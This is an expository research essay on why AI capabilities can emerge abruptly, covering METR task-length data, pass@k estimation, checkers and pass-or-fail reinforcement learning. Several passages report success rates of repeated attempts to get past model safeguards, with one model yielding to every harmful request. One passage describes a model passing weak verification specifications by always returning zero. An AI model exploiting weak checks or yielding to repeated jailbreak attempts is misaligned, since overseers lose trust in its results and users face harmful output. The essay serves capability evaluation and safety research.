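If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, the tasks it completes 5% of the time should be 58 times as long as those it completes 95% of the time. In METR's data, success declines much more gradually with task length. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6, meaning that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. At that slope, the ratio is about 900.

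In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant failure rate and accepted a reanalysis that had fitted METR's data with the formula exp(−(t/s)^k), where t is task length. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. Because k was below 1, Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute of work the further it gets into a task. Newer models had improved mainly through a larger s, which stretches the curve to longer tasks, while k had hardly changed.

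The same curve would appear if no agent became more reliable during a task. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks have a much higher rate than others of the same length. The few successes on very long tasks then come mostly from the easy ones, so overall success declines slowly as tasks get longer. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved that curves like METR's can't show whether agents become more reliable during a task, however much data goes into them. With a slope of 0.6, the curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

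Running the same task repeatedly can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task of a given length, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Khanal and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but succeeded on all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time. If every task had had the same 61% chance, all eight attempts would have succeeded about 2% of the time.

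METR's tasks also vary a lot in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. They would have expected about 60% if an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

Ruiqi Zhao used such repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task, and found no evidence that it falls. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, they also pointed to a rise for most of the strongest models, but not when Zhao analyzed tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated times separately. These results all assume, among other things, that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. An apparent rise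 could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time, even if the AI's reliability doesn't change during a task.

Mixing easy and hard tasks makes progress on a benchmark look smoother than progress on its individual tasks. For example, if half of a benchmark's tasks take ten steps and half take a thousand, the error rate per step must fall about 2,000-fold to raise the average score from 5% to 95%, although neither kind of task alone needs more than a 58-fold fall. A gentle slope on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that success at a single exact task, such as writing an exploit for a particular program, would rise gently. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and found that separating success on a typical task from average success changed the estimated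 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

The time a task takes people is also an inconsistent measure of how many chances it offers for a fatal mistake. Khanal and colleagues compared tasks that take people less than five minutes with tasks that take two hours or more. Agents' average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

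If many tasks are about equally difficult, combining them in one measure does little to smooth out sudden gains. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all alike in average difficulty for AI. A modest improvement can therefore move a model's time horizon through most of that range, so a tenfold increase within it may reflect much less progress than a tenfold increase elsewhere.

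### Repairing mistakes

An exact task requires only the final output to be right. A model writing a program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. The formula should then use the rate of mistakes that remain in the final output.

If a model repairs a fixed share of its mistakes, it succeeds earlier, but its success rate rises no more sharply. Repairing nine-tenths of them has the same effect as making the task ten times shorter. But better models probably also repair a larger share of their mistakes, in which case the rate of unrepaired mistakes falls faster than the original error rate.

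Suppose a model can tell whether each step worked and gets one fresh try if it didn't. A step now fails only if both tries fail. If the tries are independent, the probability of this is the square of the original error rate. On a hundred-step task with 95.5% step accuracy, the second try raises success from 1% to 82%. Going from 5% to 95% success then requires a 7.6-fold cut in the original error rate, instead of a 58-fold cut. Self-correction can therefore make a capability appear earlier and more abruptly as models improve. The benefit is smaller if the second try tends to repeat the first mistake, as it will when the model has misunderstood something.

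Older models showed little useful self-correction in these experiments. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running totals each turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checking filled up the limited amount of text they could process, and their performance then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Agents also rarely recovered from a first mistake in Mittal's study, but the models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were far behind the best agents by the time the study came out.

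These results are a poor guide to tasks where the environment reveals mistakes. A model rechecking a sum can rely only on its own arithmetic, but a model writing code can run it to check for errors. Humans may also do better on long tasks partly because they are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord suggested this explanation in 2025 after noticing that human success rates in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. But the human data combine people of different abilities, and averaging over them would also slow the decline.

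### One step that blocks everything

The formula also treats all steps as equally hard. Suppose a model gets each of 99 steps right 99.99% of the time, but the remaining step only 20% of the time. It completes the task about 20% of the time, and making the other 99 steps perfect would add less than one percentage point. Its average step accuracy is 99.2%, which would give 44% success if every step were that accurate.

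When a task has one hard step and the rest are easy, the success rate for the whole task follows the success rate for the hard step. If success at that step rises from 20% to 40% to 80% over several model generations, success on the whole task rises just as gradually, however many easy steps there are. If the hard step depends on a skill that models acquire suddenly, success on the whole task also rises suddenly, and a score that counts completed steps hardly changes beforehand.

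Training loss might not reveal such a skill either. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao describes a simplified model of learning in which skills are separate units and the most commonly used ones are learned first. The remaining loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills not yet learned. Each rare skill contributes little to the loss, so the loss falls smoothly as these skills are learned one by one. But a task that depends on a rare skill goes from impossible to possible when that skill is learned. This shows that smooth loss is compatible with sudden abilities, but not that exploit writing or any other dangerous task works this way.

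Averaging over many exploits smooths progress if each has a different bottleneck, but not if they all share one, such as a common defence.

Evaluators can look for a bottleneck by recording where attempts fail. Failures caused by small, independent errors are spread across the whole task, while those caused by a bottleneck cluster at the same point. On a capability ladder, the warning sign would be a model that reliably reaches one rung and almost never gets past it. How far the model is from full success then depends on that one step, even if many rungs remain above it.

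## Repeated attempts and success rates too low for a small test to see

A model that succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time. An evaluator who sees those ten failures may report that the model lacks the capability. If the next model then succeeds on half its attempts, the capability will seem to have appeared abruptly, even if the success rate had been rising over several earlier models.

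### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that n failures leave plausible:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

At 95% confidence, a single failure in one attempt rules out only true success rates above 95%, ten failures in ten attempts rule out rates above 26%, and 300 failures in 300 attempts rule out rates above about 1%. If the true rate is 0.8%, an evaluator needs about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

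| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 300 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each row were a new generation of model, an evaluator who made ten attempts with each would probably see no successes from the first three generations and at least one from the fourth, even though the success rate had grown tenfold each time.

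Benchmarks usually spread their attempts over many tasks. If a model tries 300 different tasks once each and fails them all, its average success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 1%, but its success rate on any particular one of them could be much higher.

### Measuring pass@k

The same assumptions give a formula for pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a rate of 1%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@500 is above 99%. Evaluators don't know p, however, and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The usual method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex and a test called HumanEval, with 164 short programming problems. An evaluator makes n attempts at a problem, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would include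 at least one of them:

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of ten attempts succeeded, half of all groups of five attempts would include that success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the first formula gives only 41%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, because underestimating p lowers the answer by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The better estimate works only when k is no larger than n, and it is zero whenever c is zero, even if p is not.

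Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem its success rate was 0.5%, which gives a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. Chen and colleagues also found that a smaller version of Codex did best with little randomness in its output when it had one attempt and with much more when it had a hundred, since varied attempts are more likely to include a good one. An evaluator who tunes a model for single attempts can therefore underestimate how well it would do for a user who makes many.

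### Sampling until the model passes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to measure success rates so low that ordinary tests record them as zero. They let a model try each question until it passed, up to 100,000 times, and divided the number of passes by the number of attempts. They tested two series of models that they had trained themselves, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters.

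One of the tests was Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task that researchers often cite as an example of an emergent ability. Small models had success rates too low for a normal test to detect, some as low as one in 100,000, but the rates rose steadily with model size. Even the largest model succeeded on only 0.26% of its attempts. It would most likely have scored zero on a test of a hundred such questions with one attempt at each.

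On Emoji Movie and two other tests, the success rates of models with N parameters roughly followed the formula exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are constants for the task. This is the compounding formula exp(−Le) with an error rate e that falls as a power of model size. Hu and colleagues fitted it to their smaller models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the results of the largest one. When they fitted each question separately, their predictions for HumanEval missed the true value by 0.05% in one series and 2.9% in the other. The errors were 1.7% on a test about dates and 19% on Emoji Movie. These are good predictions, but the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one down.

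Another group of eight tasks asked the models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula predicts. On the other three, the smallest models never passed, which left too few points to judge. Compounding errors can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step of a task improves according to the formula, each at its own pace, success on the whole task can't grow faster than the formula predicts. The easy steps bring quick gains at first, but later the slowest-improving step limits success on the whole task.

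They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task. One that starts worse but improves faster will eventually overtake the others, and growth speeds up when it does. A curve with two mechanisms fit the results better, but it had twice as many adjustable constants, each task had only 20 questions, and the researchers call their check of this idea superficial. Whatever the cause, a tiny success rate in a small model shows that a dangerous capability has begun to form. Because growth can accelerate, extrapolating from that rate could give too late a date for a reliable version.

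Repeated sampling works only where random guesses almost never succeed, as in exploit writing and other tasks that require exact outputs. On a four-option exam, random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on average, which hides any small improvement. For such exams, Wu and Lo propose extrapolating performance on easy and hard questions separately.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

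Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how many more problems language models solve when allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt reached the right answer.

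Repeated attempts also let a cheaper model fix more faults for less money than a more expensive one. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. When every model used the same harness, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

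These gains come more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests. If a model solves a problem 50% of the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in a thousand, and each further attempt halves it. Over a whole benchmark, Brown and colleagues often found something closer to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts removes about the same fraction of the problems still unsolved.

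In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced this difference to the mix of easy and hard problems. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most problems on which its success rate is well above 1/k. The unsolved problems mostly have lower rates, and how quickly their share shrinks depends on how many are extremely hard. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the unsolved share falls as k^(−b) when the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law implies that success rates near zero are distributed this way.

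The data included 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that researchers had used in repeated attempts to get past models' safeguards. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the simple formula predicts. One model, Llama 3 8B, showed no power law on the harmful requests. Every request got through within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard cases slowed the fall in the average failure rate.

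A benchmark score therefore rises more gradually with repeated attempts than the chance of success on a single task does, just as it rises more gradually between models. On a single task, going from a 5% to a 95% chance of success takes about 58 times as many attempts, whatever the success rate per attempt. On a benchmark with many very hard problems, the same rise in score can take thousands of times as many.

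### Estimates from small samples

Making 10,000 attempts at every task takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to predict pass@k from far fewer attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that success rates across a benchmark follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They fit this distribution to the observed successes and failures and spend more attempts on the problems that look hardest.

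They tested this on programming, mathematics and attempts to get past safeguards, checking the estimates against existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph often gave success rates above 100%. The method used by Schaeffer and colleagues consistently gave estimates that were too low when k was large. The new method was the most accurate, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. In a simulation with 64 problems and an average of four attempts at each, its typical error in pass@1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the older method. But the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a beta distribution, so this test favoured the new method.

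Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, try to estimate a model's success rate on new questions without repeated sampling. They train a simple *probe*, which predicts the success rate from the model's internal activity as it processes a question. On 500 mathematics problems, the typical error was 15 to 22 percentage points for pass@1 and 5 to 12 points for pass@64, depending on the model. This may be accurate enough for deciding which questions should get more computing time, but it is far too coarse to distinguish a success rate of 1% from zero.

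A developer faces a related problem when it tests a model on a few hundred prompts and users then send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each test prompt's probability of producing an unwanted output, even if no such output appears in the test. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the maximum expected among many more prompts. The extrapolation uses a result from extreme value theory. If only one prompt in n has a probability above q, then −log(−log q) should rise linearly with log n.

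They used 100 to 1,000 harmful prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was about fiftyfold because some misses were very large. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts.

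Most of these tests calculated the probability of one specific output directly from the model. This takes little compute, but it misses other outputs that would serve a user equally well, and an exploit can usually take many forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, with an average error of 17 percentage points. They also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which would not be true of an attacker who keeps adapting.

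### What a checker makes of a low success rate

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a user who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one output that works. Without a quick, reliable way to check the outputs, though, the user can't tell which three or so work, and one picked at random still has only a 1% chance of working.

Even fairly sensible ways of choosing among repeated attempts recover only part of the gain from making them. Chen and colleagues had an improved version of Codex attempt each HumanEval problem a hundred times. They solved 77.5% of the problems when they used each problem's own tests to pick a program, but 44.5% when they picked the program with the highest average probability per token under the model. That is not much above the 37.7% solved with a single attempt.

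More attempts can widen the gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of mathematics problems with a hundred attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. They tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote and with a second model trained to score answers, but the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote is bound to miss a correct answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts.

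Checkers also make mistakes, which matter most when successes are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every output that works and 1% of those that don't. If the model succeeds on 20% of attempts, an accepted output works 96% of the time. If the model succeeds on 1%, an accepted output works only about half the time, and at 0.1% it works 9% of the time. More attempts don't improve these odds, because they produce false passes and real ones in the same proportion.

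Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in practice when they ran programs that had passed HumanEval's ordinary tests through a much longer set. Programs from weaker models failed the longer tests more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar problem in mathematics. Making more attempts did not remove solutions that automatic marking accepted but marking by hand rejected, and these solutions were more common on harder problems.

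Software that checks formal proofs does not accept wrong ones. Tests of exploits are nearly as reliable, because an attacker can run an exploit against a copy of the target and see whether it gains control. Laboratory results are much harder to check. At a 1% success rate, a user needs a hundred attempts on average for one success. Checking that many takes less than two hours at a minute each, but almost two years if each check takes a week in a laboratory.

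A good checker therefore makes a capability useful well before a small test can detect it. With 1,000 checked attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 5% to 95% as the success rate per attempt rises from 0.005% to 0.3%. Even at 0.3%, an evaluator making ten attempts would see no successes 97% of the time. A developer can also use the checker to train the model on its rare successes, which may raise its success rate.

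### When more attempts do not help

Repeated attempts can help much less than a benchmark's average success rate suggests, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in METR's data. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt at every task, 300 attempts per task will solve about 95% of the tasks. A model that solves 1% of the tasks every time and the rest never also averages 1%, but 300 attempts per task will still solve only 1% of them.

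The opposite error is possible when an agent can learn from its failures. Kazdan and colleagues assume every attempt starts afresh and exclude methods in which a model reads an error message and revises its code. An agent that does this well may need far fewer attempts than the formula predicts.

Some success rates are zero or too close to zero to matter in practice. All eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested on programming-contest problems failed every problem in all 10,000 attempts. By the bound for zero successes, each model's rate on each problem was probably below 0.03%. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write any program, but this has no practical use when the probability is so low. Common sampling settings also exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some outputs impossible.

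A model can also score zero on a problem because the test is wrong. Llama-3-70B attempted each of 128 school mathematics problems 10,000 times and failed every attempt on only one, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. Brown and colleagues also checked 122 programming-contest problems and found 35 where the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

A real target may allow only one attempt. A failed exploit can crash the program or alert its owner, and a failed synthesis can use up materials that are hard to replace. An attacker who has an accurate copy of the target can practice on it until an attempt works, then use that version on the real target. Without a copy, the attacker depends on the success rate for a single attempt, and a rate of 1% is of little use against one particular target. But an attacker who doesn't mind which target they compromise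 could try a hundred similar ones and expect about one success.

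## How training on pass-or-fail rewards can cause real jumps

A developer with a checker can use it to reward a model's rare successes during training, which makes them more common. A single training run can take a model from almost never succeeding at a task to succeeding nearly every time. A larger test sample might show the rise beginning earlier, but no change in scoring would remove it, because the model itself has changed.

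### Learning from marked answers

*Reinforcement learning* adjusts a model so that outputs that earn a reward become more likely. For tasks with a checker, developers often use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. The checker marks each answer 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the standard deviation of the marks. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
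4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one answer in a group of 16 works, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failed answer's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 work. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model also learns nothing under several other standard methods when every attempt fails.

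If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of groups that contain both successes and failures is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 56% |

A model whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 5% can therefore learn from about 35 times as many groups. Each success makes further successes more likely, so learning speeds up.

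A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a single adjustable number θ determines the success rate through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training moves θ in proportion to the slope of that curve (leaving out the division by the standard deviation). Then

speed at which p rises ∝ p²(1 − p)²

When successes are rare, a tenfold higher success rate makes learning a hundred times faster. As its success rate rises from 0.1% to 90%, the model spends 88% of the time below 1%. A graph of the success rate would show a long flat stretch and then a jump, even though the model learned by the same rule throughout. Real models have billions of parameters, and practice on one problem helps with others, so the exact figures won't apply to them.

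### When no attempt succeeds

If the starting model never succeeds, this process can't begin. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved, and none of them ever received a reward. Two of the methods try to credit good intermediate steps, but they estimate a step's value by how often attempts continued from it succeed. If no attempt succeeds, they estimate every step's value as zero. Training these two about five times longer didn't help. When the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, every method solved the task.

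The usual remedy is to reward partial success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, describes pass-or-fail rewards as a cliff that graded rewards turn into a ramp. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes edit distance as one such graded reward. Schaeffer and colleagues had used a version of the same measure to make jumps in arithmetic performance disappear from their graphs. A developer can therefore use a graded score both to reveal hidden progress and to train the model.

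### From no successes to nearly all

The clearest example of a jump during training is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). *Grokking* originally meant that a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. Sun and colleagues use the word for a long period of near-zero reward followed by a sudden rise.

They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a programming task. They invented a language and puzzles for it so that no model could have seen the solutions. In the main experiment, a program had to accept only robots whose tape contained a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Its average success rate was probably below 0.03%, by the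 bound for zero successes.

Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 other puzzles of the same kind, and the result depended on the reward:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress that levelled off after about 100 steps, with full passes below 0.01% |
| Share of tests passed at first, then pass-or-fail | Full passes below 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

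The warm-up on partial credit probably worked because it made full successes just common enough to learn from. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would write a working program about once every 13 steps.

Sun and colleagues think the model discovered the key strategy at the moment of the jump. The success rate alone can't confirm this, since gradual learning can also produce a long plateau and a steep rise. Either way, the change was quick. A thousand steps took about three days on 16 graphics processors, so the 450-step plateau lasted less than a day and a half.

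The same pattern appeared with a second type of puzzle and with a 14-billion-parameter model. It also appeared when the 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Pass-or-fail rewards were enough from the start on this task because the model could already solve a few of the problems. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to 70%. The trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, but almost none that required a different kind of motion.

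The warm-up didn't always work. On a harder type of Manufactoria puzzle, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, but the model never passed every test for a puzzle. Practice on easier pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the main task, but practice on number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty did not.

### When learning is steady

Many models learn steadily from pass-or-fail rewards because they already succeed fairly often. On a standard set of mathematics problems, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that adding a graded reward reduced the training steps needed to reach the same accuracy by only about 10%.

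Formally verified code is a harder case, because a program counts as correct only if software can prove that it meets its specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) first raised a model's average reward on unseen tasks from 0.022 to 0.581. Part of this gain came from weak specifications. One task required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Tan then removed such tasks and trained a larger model that could revise its code after reading error messages. The share of unseen tasks it solved within four tries rose from 5% to 31%, without a long period at zero.

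The model first learned to write its answers in the required format, then to write programs that compiled, and finally, more slowly, to write programs that could be proved correct. But it received a reward of 0.1 for a program that compiled but failed verification. This gave it easier goals to reach along the way, so the experiment was not a pure test of pass-or-fail rewards.

A range of easier problems can serve the same purpose without any partial credit. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to multiply whole numbers and rewarded only exact answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that practised on three-digit or four-digit numbers exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When it practised only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to multiply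 four-, five- and six-digit numbers, each in a separate run.

The researchers then mixed problems of different lengths. When the lengths were close together, the models learned them one after another, and accuracy on each new length began to rise soon after accuracy on the one before. When the gaps were large, accuracy on the next length stayed at zero for a long time before jumping, and the models never learned the longest problems.

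Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that learns tasks of L steps. The strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ), where Δ measures how strongly the network favours the right next step. If Δ is 0.5, the signal from a five-step task is about a trillion times stronger than that from a 45-step task. Practice on short tasks raises Δ until slightly longer ones also produce a usable signal. If the next task is much longer, Δ must first get very close to 1, and by then the short tasks produce almost no signal.

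In this theory, when tasks are closely spaced in length, the model starts to succeed at each new length sooner, but its success rate at that length still rises quickly once it starts. Training on a broad mixture of tasks can therefore raise average success smoothly even though the model learns each level of difficulty abruptly. However, tasks in the theory differ only in their number of steps, while hard problems often require different skills from easy ones.

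### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches models anything new. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that trained models do better than the models they started from when each gets one attempt per problem, but that the original models catch up or overtake them when both get many attempts. On this view, training mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

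Later experiments support this for ordinary training on mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate on competition problems from 10% to 19%. They had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found similarly sparse changes in models trained with three different algorithms and concludes that reinforcement learning selects among existing behaviours.

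But small changes in wording can redirect a whole solution, and the original model might rarely make the right combination of changes on its own. Zhang and colleagues also made the original model favour its most likely answers more strongly, but this did not reproduce the improvement on the competition problems.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary training lowered the share of problems models solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they also gave the models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, that share rose by 9.8 points. The worked solutions came from a teacher, though, so this doesn't show that the models could have found them through pass-or-fail rewards alone.

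The puzzle experiment is better evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, because the starting model failed every attempt and nobody showed it a solution. But 128 failures per puzzle can't rule out a very low success rate, so whether an ability counts as new or just very rare depends partly on how many attempts researchers make.

For a user with a good checker, the benefit of training also depends on how many attempts they can make. If training raises a model's success rate at writing exploits from 1% to 50% per attempt, an attacker who could already make and check 300 attempts mainly gains speed, while an attacker limited to one attempt gains far more. If the starting rate was one in a million, both gain a capability they didn't have before.

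### Different outcomes from identical runs

Chance can also determine whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* studied this in ordinary training, where models learn to predict text without rewards. The researchers trained many copies of the same model and changed only the *random seed*, which sets random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

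In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of networks that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of networks that mostly failed. As network size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A developer who trains only one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth rise or a sudden one, depending on the random seeds.

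The clusters remained under a continuous score based on the loss for the worst-predicted token in each answer, so pass-or-fail scoring can't be the whole explanation. There was also a real size threshold below which no network generalized to longer numbers. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that threshold.

The researchers found similar clusters in a grammar task and in a test with larger models. In the larger-model test, they reset part of Qwen2.5 models and retrained them on news text mixed with questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, using 80 seeds. When 10% of the text came from MMLU, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero and others 25% or more. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. Guessing gives 25%, so the split was mainly between models that had learned to answer in the required format and models that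 had not.

These results may be weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and learn many tasks at once. Developers can't afford to train hundreds of copies to find out. But training on many tasks doesn't necessarily even out the effects of chance on any particular skill. In the retraining experiment, the overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster even though the MMLU results split into two.

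Luck could matter even more in reinforcement learning, where a run can stall until the first success. Suppose a model succeeds once in a million attempts and makes 768 attempts per step, as in the puzzle experiment. It then has a 54% chance of at least one success in 1,000 steps. If a developer ran this training twice, there would be about an even chance that only one of the two runs would produce any successes.

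### Why a checker can speed up progress

Frontier developers train on many kinds of problems at once, which should make long plateaus less common because easier problems prepare a model for harder ones. But Sun and colleagues warn that in a large mixture, each very hard problem comes up rarely and average scores don't show progress on it. A narrow skill could therefore jump while the overall score rises steadily. It could also improve without any training aimed at it, as Anthropic reports happened with Mythos Preview's exploit skills.

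Automatic checkers let developers train on far more attempts than people could mark, and they don't have to be perfect. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs while reversing all the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score with correct results, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of about four points. A 20% error rate still leaves about 60% of the average learning signal, because the wrong results cancel out only some of the correct ones.

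Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones. When a small language model judged the programs in place of tests, the best score was 0.70, compared with 0.90 for accurate tests. A larger judge raised the score to 0.87. Even random errors could be serious when successes are rare, because false passes can then outnumber real ones and the model would learn mostly from mistakes. The starting model in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues already scored 0.49, so the results don't cover this case.

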